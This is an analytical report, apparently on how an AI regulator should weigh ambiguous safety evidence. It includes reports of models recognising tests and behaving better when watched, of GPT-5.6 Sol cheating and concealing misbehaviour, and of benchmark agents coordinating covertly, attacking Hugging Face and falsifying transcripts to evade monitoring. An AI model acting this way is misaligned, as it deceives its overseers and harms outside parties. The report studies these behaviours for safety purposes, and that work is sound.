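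A developer who keeps modifying an AI system puts the regulator in a similar position. After two passes on her original test, the highest probability of danger was 0.14%. If the developer then updates the system, the regulator has to add the chance that the update made a safe system dangerous. She can still release it only if she can put that chance below about 0.86%, and further tests of the old version won't help her estimate it. She could test each new version from the beginning, or look for evidence about updates in general, such as how often past ones introduced dangerous behaviour.

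## What AI safety research has done to the range of risk

Researchers who study real AI systems report failure rates, capability estimates and incidents. They rarely give a range of probabilities for catastrophe, so how their findings affect the regulator's figures has to be inferred. Only a finding that lowers the upper probability of danger can end her precaution. Some findings raise only the lower probability, and others are too unreliable to change either one.

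### Tests that a system can recognise

In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking a rule. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also measured evaluation awareness, a model's awareness that it is being tested. In one experimental run, the rate at which a model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. They found that a model acts covertly less often when it believes it is being tested, so they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the fall in covert actions.

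This is why awareness makes a pass ambiguous. The system may behave well anywhere, or only where it recognises that people are checking.

The measured rate may not be the right value of *r* for the regulator's calculation. In the earlier example of tests that share a flaw, *r* was the fraction of dangerous systems that recognise the test, and the likelihood ratio could never fall below it. If *r* were 2%, a long run of passes would lower the 10% prior to 0.22% and she could release the system, but if *r* were 20.6%, she would hold the system however many tests it passed.

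But the 20.6% figure measures only how often one model showed awareness of being tested. It does not estimate *r*, the share of dangerous systems that would hide their danger by behaving well. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rate of awareness could be higher than the measured one. It can also mention the test and behave no differently. Counting how often a model shows awareness therefore cannot give the regulator the upper bound on *r* it needs.

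METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour. METR's staff also saw substantial awareness of the evaluation in the model's reasoning. They found the overt misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught this, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

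This is coherent, because if a clean record would be bad news, visible cheating has to be good news. But it can leave the regulator unsure whether cheating should raise or lower her estimate of the risk. Suppose she thinks that half of all safe systems cheat visibly in tests, and that for dangerous ones the figure could be anything from 20% to 80%. This is another case of dilation, because her range of 0.1% to 10% becomes 0.04% to 15.1% whether or not she sees cheating. The figures are invented, but she has a real argument from METR's reasoning that dangerous systems might visibly cheat less often than safe ones, and one from common sense that they might do so more often.

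METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release can't settle the matter, because settling it would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. Under the conditions of METR's own access, OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Measuring what a system can do

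Capability tests can put an upper bound on risk even when a system's disposition is unknown. If a system would do serious harm only if it were both able and disposed to, the probability of harm can't exceed the probability that it is able. A regulator who could put the probability that it is able at no more than 0.5% could release the system without knowing anything about its intentions. METR takes this approach with current models, and treats capability as the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for now.

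METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

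| How METR scores the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The intervals reflect uncertainty from the limited number of tasks, but not uncertainty about which row to use. More runs of the same tasks might narrow each interval but would not settle that choice. This report therefore classes the gap between the rows as ambiguity about how to interpret the evidence, although METR doesn't use the word "ambiguity". METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

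The last row, which a strict worst-case reader would use, seems to overstate the model's ability. Finding an answer in hidden files does not show that a model can do 270 hours of honest engineering, and that figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The first row can understate the model's ability because it counts every run with cheating as a failure, even though the model may also have been able to solve the task honestly.

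METR still reached a conclusion, using benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and therefore did not think the model could fully automate AI research. This is the clearest case in the recent evidence of a finding that lowers an upper probability. METR could draw this conclusion because the other evidence did not obviously share the flaw in the time-horizon tasks.

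Such evidence has two limits. First, completing a task proves that a system can do it, but failing may only mean that the testers didn't draw out its full ability or that it underperformed on purpose. Capability tests are therefore better at raising a lower bound on ability than at lowering an upper one. Second, any reassurance from these tests weakens as systems become more capable. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can already complete some tasks that would take people weeks, and METR expects disposition to matter more as capabilities grow.

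### Incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed independent account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment, on a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by accident, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another messages through a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

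The agents seem to have wanted a passing score. They learned how to produce the correct answers to their tasks within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by the member of Redwood Research who worked on the investigation. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

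Before July, someone could have thought there was almost no chance that agents kept apart by design would find each other, divide up the work and attack an outside company while recognising that this was out of scope. The incident made that estimate untenable for agents like these, which raised the lower probability of this kind of failure.

It is much harder to say how far it rose. Under Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with two imaginary trials, if there had been 100 comparable evaluations and no such failure, the chance of one in the next evaluation would be between 0 and 2%. With one failure among the 100, it would be between 1% and 2.9%. These ranges depend on the number of comparable evaluations, and nobody outside the companies knows whether that is 100 or 10,000. Counting agents instead of evaluations doesn't help, because the 700 agents shared a message board and so were not independent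 trials.

A fuller investigation could supply some of the missing numbers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including the ability to rerun the models in similar situations and to search training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. Both would show how often the behaviour occurs in cases that weren't selected for being spectacular. In the July investigation, three people had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation's scope did not include earlier incidents during training.

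This failure is less direct evidence about catastrophe. Someone who expects AI systems to seize power can point to the agents' coordination, persistence and attempts to tamper with records, while a skeptic can reply that the agents were pursuing a benchmark score and that nothing in the episode resembles an attempt to take control from humans. If the regulator thinks the incident could be anything from slightly less likely to three times as likely in a world where such systems are dangerous, compared with one where they aren't (a likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 3), her range widens from 0.1%–10% to 0.08%–25%, almost entirely because the upper probability rises.

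The incident also bears on METR's earlier reassurance. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26 and listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring as one of the good signs. Twelve days later, agents running that model and others began a collaboration that lasted days. Evaluations and ordinary internal use are different settings, so the incident doesn't show that the monitoring was worthless. But anyone who had lowered their upper probability because they expected OpenAI's monitoring to catch worse behaviour has a reason to raise it again.

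Incidents also change what people do. Once a developer has repaired its isolation and monitoring, the next system faces different controls, and the old failure rate may no longer apply. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI catastrophes. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything on the scale of a global catastrophe could happen. On that view, a visible failure can lower the probability of a later and larger one. Whether it does depends on how institutions respond, and nobody can put a single probability on that either.

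### Research on the tests themselves

A tighter limit on how often dangerous systems pass a test can reduce the number of runs the regulator needs by thousands, so research that improves the tests could in principle lower the upper probability more than testing does.

Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal workings directly. It could reveal that a model has recognised a test even when its output doesn't mention it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the document published with the model to describe its testing) reports an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal representations connected with recognising a test. In some tests, the model then misbehaved more often. This confirms by a different method that recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour during it, and it gives testers a way to measure the effect.

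But researchers can suppress only the representations they have found. If a model still behaves well afterwards, it may be well disposed, or it may be recognising the test in some way they missed. The method therefore gives a lower bound on how much awareness matters, while the regulator wants an upper bound. Finding one would require an estimate of how often the method misses a case, perhaps by training models with a known hidden tendency and checking whether interpretability researchers detect it. Even then, deliberately trained tendencies may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

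Checks on stated reasoning work differently. Current models write out a chain of thought before they act, and a monitor can read it. These records were what allowed the July investigators to say anything about motive. The regulator could count a pass as clean only if the monitor finds nothing suspicious. Suppose a dangerous system that recognises the test passes 95% of the time, the monitor catches a fraction *c* of those passes, and it never flags a safe system. Clean passes by dangerous systems then have a ceiling of

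$$0.95\,(1-c)$$

Any value of *c* above about 5% brings this below the 90% rate for safe systems, so a clean pass becomes evidence of safety and the dilation disappears. If *c* is 50% and the monitor's chance of catching the system is independent each time, four clean passes in a row are enough for release. One clean pass is enough only if *c* is at least about 91%.

These figures are much more encouraging than those for the test alone, but they depend on a lower limit for *c* that remains valid when a system is trying to hide. METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company does not train against the chain of thought, which would put pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. But the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. In the Hugging Face case, agents researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about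 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small successful falsifications. A monitor can't catch anything left out of the transcripts it reads. It is also doubtful that the checks are independent, since a system that has learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning will probably do so every time.

Automated alignment research is meant to fix failures as well as detect them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten well-known failures to reduce, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on small models of roughly two to seven billion parameters, and kept those that improved scores on three to five public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues checked whether the fixes were real using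 a benchmark the agents never saw and an open-ended audit in which another AI system tries over several turns to provoke bad behaviour.

For all ten failures, the best method improved the unseen benchmark and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the humans had at most eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

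Training that lowers a failure rate in tests has no obvious effect on the range. It may have made the model safer, or it may have taught the model to pass tests of that sort, which would raise the upper probability that concerns the regulator. Chen and colleagues found that methods that improved only one benchmark did not generalise, which is direct evidence that something like the second possibility happens. Using several benchmarks solved this for the failures they studied. Their results are a good reason to lower the upper probability of those failures in those models. They are much weaker evidence about a model that can tell a benchmark from ordinary use, because the unseen benchmark and the audit are both tests. The study also leaves out problems that are hard to measure, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report.

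Success here could even make the regulator's task harder for a while. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If developers can fix failures this cheaply, they may change their models more often, and she can learn less about a model from tests run before it changed.

### Whether experts have converged

Another way to look for a narrower range is to check whether informed people's estimates have moved closer together. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was the first large attempt to measure this. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters worked through four stages of deliberation between June and October. Some were experts in particular risks and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, rewarded persuasive arguments as well as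 accurate forecasts. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, and neither group persuaded the other much.

The Institute followed this with a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

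| | Concerned group, median | Sceptical group, median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Time spent on the project | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2045 | 2450 |

Measured in odds, the gap between the medians fell from a factor of about 330 to about 210, but three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive after GPT-4's release, not to anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

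One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could replicate by itself and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimates, and years without one would lower the estimates of the concerned. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair from opposite camps from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The concerned most wanted evidence about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics most wanted evidence about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking.

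The forecasting record so far doesn't show whether superforecasters or experts predict better, so a decision maker can't yet use a selective updating rule to drop one group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, so a likelihood threshold would keep both. Both also underestimated progress in AI, which suggests that the true answer may sometimes lie outside the range they span.

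Since 2025 the Institute has also run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A committee of these experts would therefore have a wide range of forecasts, and most members would also be far from sure of their own.

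The 2026 surveys are more suggestive of convergence, but not conclusive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 people who rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in April or May 2026. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17 points. Among all participants, 15% moved up by more than a point, 11% moved down by more than a point, and the rest changed by a point or less. The averages of two groups can converge without the individuals in them disagreeing any less. The ratings also measure the expected size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, rather than risk specifically.

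Medians hide the spread in the same way. Suppose five advisers estimate the probability of danger at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, and a year later their estimates are 0.1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 10%. The median has tripled, but the range and the regulator's decision have not changed.

The panel's latest forecasts of catastrophe come as medians. The question concerned an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years:

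| If AI progress to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts and superforecasters give similar probabilities for smaller AI disasters. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. There is already relevant experience with this kind of harm, and the agreement does not extend to catastrophe.

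Another large survey is hard to compare with the table because it set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which people answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how others replied. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks a mean probability above 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments took no further measures. A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, whereas the panel in the table used a threshold of hundreds of millions of deaths. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few high answers can pull up. We can therefore infer very little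 about how much experts disagree from the difference between the two surveys.

If the answers in a Delphi study converged from round to round, the participants may have been learning, or just averaging one another's answers as in DeGroot's model, which requires no new evidence about AI.

### Ordinary learning or incompatible readings

One view is that evidence is accumulating as usual, and that a wide range of risk estimates is normal a few years into studying a new technology. The disputants have named observations that would change their views. Some of their disagreement is about how fast AI will progress, which the next few years will show, and the panel's forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on that speed. Priors can also move apart in the short run and still merge later.

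The other view is that people read the same evidence differently and will go on doing so. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned thought of the species that humans drove to extinction. The two groups hardly differed on whether AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned), so faster progress alone would not bring them together. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that people who disagree about what a signal means may never agree on the underlying question, even with unlimited signals. For example, one person can take the visible cheating in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as a warning and another can take it as a sign that the monitoring works, and more instances of cheating would not settle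 their disagreement.

The lack of convergence since 2022 is weaker support for this second view than it seems. If one of the best cruxes closes about 5% of the gap when it resolves in 2030, we should expect almost no movement by 2026 on either view. The equal forecasting records don't help much either, since the 38 questions were short-term and the groups had often agreed about short-term developments. The Hugging Face breach may be a better test, because it is a real-world demonstration of the kind the sceptics said would influence them. However, it isn't the crux as they defined it, and it happened after the panel's 2026 forecasts.

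Andrew Lohn suggests a third possibility, that part of the disagreement is about how much anyone knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, applies the Dempster-Shafer theory behind Dempster's rule to these forecasts. He divides an opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance, with the three adding up to 1. The probability a person states is then

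$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

which leaves the ignorance out. The concerned group's initial 25% and the sceptics' 0.1% could come from the same evidence for catastrophe:

| | For catastrophe | Against | Ignorance | Stated probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | about 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | about 99.9% |

A claim's plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. In this illustration, the sceptics think they know a good deal about why a catastrophe won't happen, while the concerned think nobody knows much.

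Lohn presents these numbers only as a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants how ignorant they felt. He also thinks the participants' arguments point to different amounts of evidence for catastrophe, and he warns that plausibility is not always an upper probability, especially after someone has combined conflicting opinions. Still, if the sceptics' triplet were roughly right, a cautious decision maker would have to hold back even on the sceptics' view. One sceptic came close to saying so during the project, writing that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same policy as a 25% chance.

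Lohn proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. Asking the same people both questions every year, and publishing the highest and lowest answers along with the median, would show whether the range is narrowing. The medians now available don't show this, because they could have moved as they did whether the highest forecasts rose, fell or stayed the same.

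## Waiting to learn about AI risk under ambiguity

A regulator who withholds an AI system this year can still release it next year, but she may be unable to undo a release. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even when release already seems worth the risk, if she expects to learn something in the meantime.

### Option value

Suppose the regulator knows that the probability of danger is 0.8%, so releasing the system is worth 0.2. Now suppose she can release it in either of two periods. A safe system is worth 0.5 in each period of use, and a dangerous one costs 99 whether she releases it in the first period or the second.

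| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then decide | 0 |
| Wait, see one test result, then decide | 0.37 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 0.50 |

If she waits and learns nothing, she will hold the system in the second period too, because half the benefit has gone and the risk is as large as before. But waiting is better than releasing now if it gives her one result from her original test, which safe systems pass 90% of the time and dangerous ones 10%. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until better information arrives *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on unspoilt land. Someone who compares only today's expected values will make irreversible choices too often.

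However, Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning does not always favour caution. Suppose the probability of danger is 5%, and the harm would not occur until the second period. The regulator can prevent it by withdrawing the system after the first period, but this would lose 0.6 because people will have come to depend on the system. If she expected to learn nothing, she would hold the system, because releasing it for good is worth −4 and releasing it for one period and then withdrawing it is worth −0.125.

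Now suppose she will learn the truth after the first period whether she releases the system or waits. Releasing it at once is then worth 0.92, because she will have to withdraw it only if it is dangerous. Waiting is worth 0.475, so the prospect of learning has made her less cautious.

Epstein's general result is that the prospect of better evidence favours acting early if the extra later value of having done so is a convex function of the person's later beliefs, and favours holding back if the function is concave. Better evidence spreads the possible later beliefs further apart, which raises the average of a convex function and lowers the average of a concave one. Many decisions, including this one, fit neither case.

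### Learning with no worst-case value

All these values assume that the regulator knows how reliable her evidence will be. Suppose the probability of danger is 0.8% again, but she knows only a ceiling on how often dangerous systems pass her test. If *q* is their pass rate, waiting and then releasing the system only after a pass is worth

$$0.446 - 0.792\,q$$

and the worst-case rule values the plan at the highest *q* she can't rule out. If dangerous systems pass at most 31% of the time, waiting for the result is at least as good as releasing now. With a ceiling between 31% and 56%, she would still act on a pass, but the information is not worth the lost period. Above 56%, she would hold the system after either result, so waiting is worth 0.

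With her original range of 0.1% to 10%, she would hold the system now anyway and loses nothing by testing it first. Waiting for two independent results is worth at least 0.27 to her if dangerous systems pass 10% of the time, but it has no guaranteed value if they might pass 90% of the time.

More ambiguity can make a person either keener to learn or unwilling to learn. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), a person chooses between a bet on an urn with known odds and a bet on an ambiguous urn, and can first pay to learn about the ambiguous one. She samples for longer as the ambiguity grows, but once it reaches a cutoff she takes the known bet immediately, without sampling. If she does sample, she ends up betting on the ambiguous urn, because a known bet good enough to accept later would have been good enough to accept at the start.

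### Investigating too long or stopping too soon

*Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, a working paper by Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), studies a person who updates every prior by Bayes' rule, decides when to stop investigating, and foresees that her worst case may change as evidence comes in. In the version published in 2024, they report that she investigates too long under modest uncertainty and may stop too early under high uncertainty, compared with someone who has a single prior.

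Their model fits a regulator who is looking for proof that a system is safe. Suppose she has about a 10% chance of finding proof each month if the system is safe, and no chance if it is dangerous. Each month of searching lowers her payoff by 0.02. Releasing a safe system is worth 1, and abandoning a dangerous one is worth 0. Abandoning a safe system now lowers her payoff by 1, because people lose something valuable. Releasing a system without proof is too risky to consider.

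With a single prior, she should search until the probability that the system is safe falls to 10%. If she starts at 50%, this takes 22 months of unsuccessful searching.

Now suppose her probability that the system is safe ranges from 50% to 58%. At first her worst case is 50%, because a lower probability of safety makes the search more likely to be futile, and she plans to give up after 22 months. By then the range has fallen to between 10% and 13%. Giving up is a mistake only if the system is safe, so her worst case is now 13%. She carries on for another three months, until the upper end of the range has also fallen to 10%.

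A wider range of priors gives her a reason to stop early. If her range starts at 50% to 90%, she would search until month 44 under the higher prior. After ten months without proof, the lower prior has fallen to 27%. Under that prior, it would be best to search until month 22, but stopping at once is better than searching until month 44. If she expects to go on too long, she may therefore quit well before month 22. In Auster and colleagues' solution, she stops at random, which hedges between abandoning a safe system and wasting years on a dangerous one.

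Greater ambiguity strengthens both tendencies and makes the stopping time less predictable. If the ambiguity is great enough, she may even search longer on average when proof is less likely to exist. The same tendencies appear when information arrives gradually instead of in a single breakthrough.

These distortions arise only if withholding a safe system is worse for the regulator than withholding a dangerous one. In her original problem, withholding a system is worth 0 whether it is safe or dangerous, so the highest probability of danger is always her worst case, and she investigates exactly as someone with a single prior of 10% would.

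### Who learns, and from what

Economists who model AI regulation disagree about delay, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume evidence of harm arrives with time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes it comes from using the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both, and for a developer who may know more than the regulator. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how much protection safety research will produce.

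| Model | Who learns | From what | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Society as a whole | The passage of time | Some sectors can stop using the technology, others can't |
| Gans | The regulator | Use of the technology | Compares reversible and irreversible adoption |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The developer, and to a lesser extent the regulator | Use and the passage of time | No, the technology can't be scaled back |
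| Gan | The developer's safety researchers | Research, which competes for computing power | No, the catastrophe is permanent |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that may prove disastrous. As long as no disaster happens, its probability falls. In their numerical example, the probability starts at 20%, and if a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. Twenty years without a disaster lower the probability to about 8%. Sectors where the damage would be smallest should adopt the technology first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

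Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) conclude that adoption of a technology should be gradual and should typically speed up over time. They find that adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster, because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster progress also makes a short delay matter less, since more of the benefit lies in the distant future.

The planner in this model has a single prior and is neutral towards risk, so all the caution comes from irreversibility. A planner who followed the worst-case rule would start from the highest probability of disaster in her set of priors and adopt the technology even more slowly. The model's weak point is its assumption that evidence arrives at the same speed however little anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mainly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early adoption could increase the risk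 or help people learn.

### Learning from use

Gans's model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that the regulator discovers this in the first period equals the share of possible users who adopt it, so full adoption reveals the truth. Suppose that use by everyone brings a benefit of 1 per period, that harmful AI also does damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. The table shows the best level of first-period adoption in his model with these invented figures.

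| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning, reversible adoption | Learning, irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everyone | Everyone | 69% |
| 27% | Nobody | Everyone | 45% |
| 30% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |

When adoption is reversible, learning from use favours going ahead even at a 30% probability of harm. The first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but learning whether to continue is worth 0.63. When adoption is irreversible, learning makes the regulator more cautious if the initial probability of harm is 20%, but bolder if it is 27%, because limited use can reveal a problem before everyone is committed.

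This argument is much weaker for catastrophes. With the regulator's original stakes in each period, learning from reversible use raises the highest acceptable probability of danger from 1% to about 1.9%, still well below her upper probability of 10%. The model also counts use as reversible if people can stop using AI, even though the damage from the first period remains. If that damage included a permanent loss of human control, people would have no second period in which to use what they had learned.

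### Limits when the developer knows more

A developer usually learns about a system before the regulator does, and may not share the regulator's priorities. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or whether it will learn anything. They find that the regulator should let the developer experiment freely up to a hard limit, and adjust that limit as she learns more.

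Free experimentation lets the developer respond to bad news. The developer is keener than the regulator to continue, so any evidence that persuades it to stop would also persuade the regulator. The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", meaning news good enough for the developer to continue but not good enough for the regulator. If the developer bears only a tenth of the damage from a dangerous system, it would release one with a probability of danger of up to about 9% when the regulator's threshold is 1%. Evidence that lowered the probability from 10% to 5% would then lead the developer to release a system that the regulator would still withhold. A tax that leaves the developer free to continue can fail badly in such cases, particularly when harm is rare and sudden, because each month without harm makes the developer a little more confident.

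In the 2026 model, the developer also learns by waiting, and the regulator's limit becomes a cap on how far the technology may advance by each date. She sets the cap at the scale she would choose herself, given what she knows by then. No rule can guarantee her more than she would get by choosing the scale herself, because the developer might know nothing that she doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap guarantees at least that much. If the developer goes more slowly than the cap allows, it does so because of bad news or to keep its options open, and on average the regulator benefits. When the technology has finitely many levels, the cap is also the only rule that gives her the best guarantee and that she would have no reason to replace later. The regulator in the earlier sections, who abandoned her plan once she saw a test result, had no such rule.

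However, this model takes the worst case only over what the developer may learn and want, so the regulator still needs a single prior to calculate the cap. If she has only a range of 0.1% to 10%, different priors in that range will give different caps, and the theorem does not determine which to use.

### A ceiling on danger and a deadline

Waiting can also give researchers time to make AI safer. Gan considers a regulator who wants to guarantee that the danger in any month stays below a ceiling and that no stage of development arrives more than a year late, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. She reasons from the worst case, so both guarantees must hold for every level of productivity in safety research that she can't rule out.

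The numbers in Gan's main scenario come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Without safety research, the final system's danger per month would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it nearly six times. If all the developer's computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan fitted to the scenario, and the whole reduction would take 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so keeping both promises is impossible if productivity is below 57% of the fitted value (17.2/30).

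Gan proves that one plan would work, but it requires a higher productivity. For the first year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety.

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can she guarantee both promises? | Five-year services lost |
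|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of the fitted value | No | – |
| 57% to 69% | Not known | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with a cheaper version of the plan | 4.1% |

At the 69% bound, the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and receive no services for the first two years.

Gan describes the scenario's figures as "judgments, not estimates". Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, and the fitted productivity rests on the AI Futures Project's guess that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan also assumes that the regulator knows how dangerous each level of capability would be without safety research, which is a large part of what people disagree about. If half of what researchers learned became useless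 as AI advanced, the plan would require research to be more productive than the fitted value.

A monthly ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. If the danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be 77%. The 8% figure is much lower because the danger is well below the ceiling for most of that time.

### What waiting costs

While the regulator waits for evidence, people go without the benefits of a system that is probably safe. How much of that benefit is worth giving up depends on how good the evidence will be. In the example with a 0.8% probability of danger, waiting for one test result is worth giving up to 69% of the benefit if dangerous systems pass 10% of the time. If they might pass 31% of the time, it is worth giving up at most half. If they might pass 88% of the time, no delay is worthwhile.

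Waiting for more results from the same type of test can cause delay with almost no benefit, because tests that share a flaw soon stop adding evidence. It might be worthwhile to spend that time developing a different type of test.

Waiting can be dangerous too, because existing systems stay in use. Gan values a short pause by

$$mA - w$$

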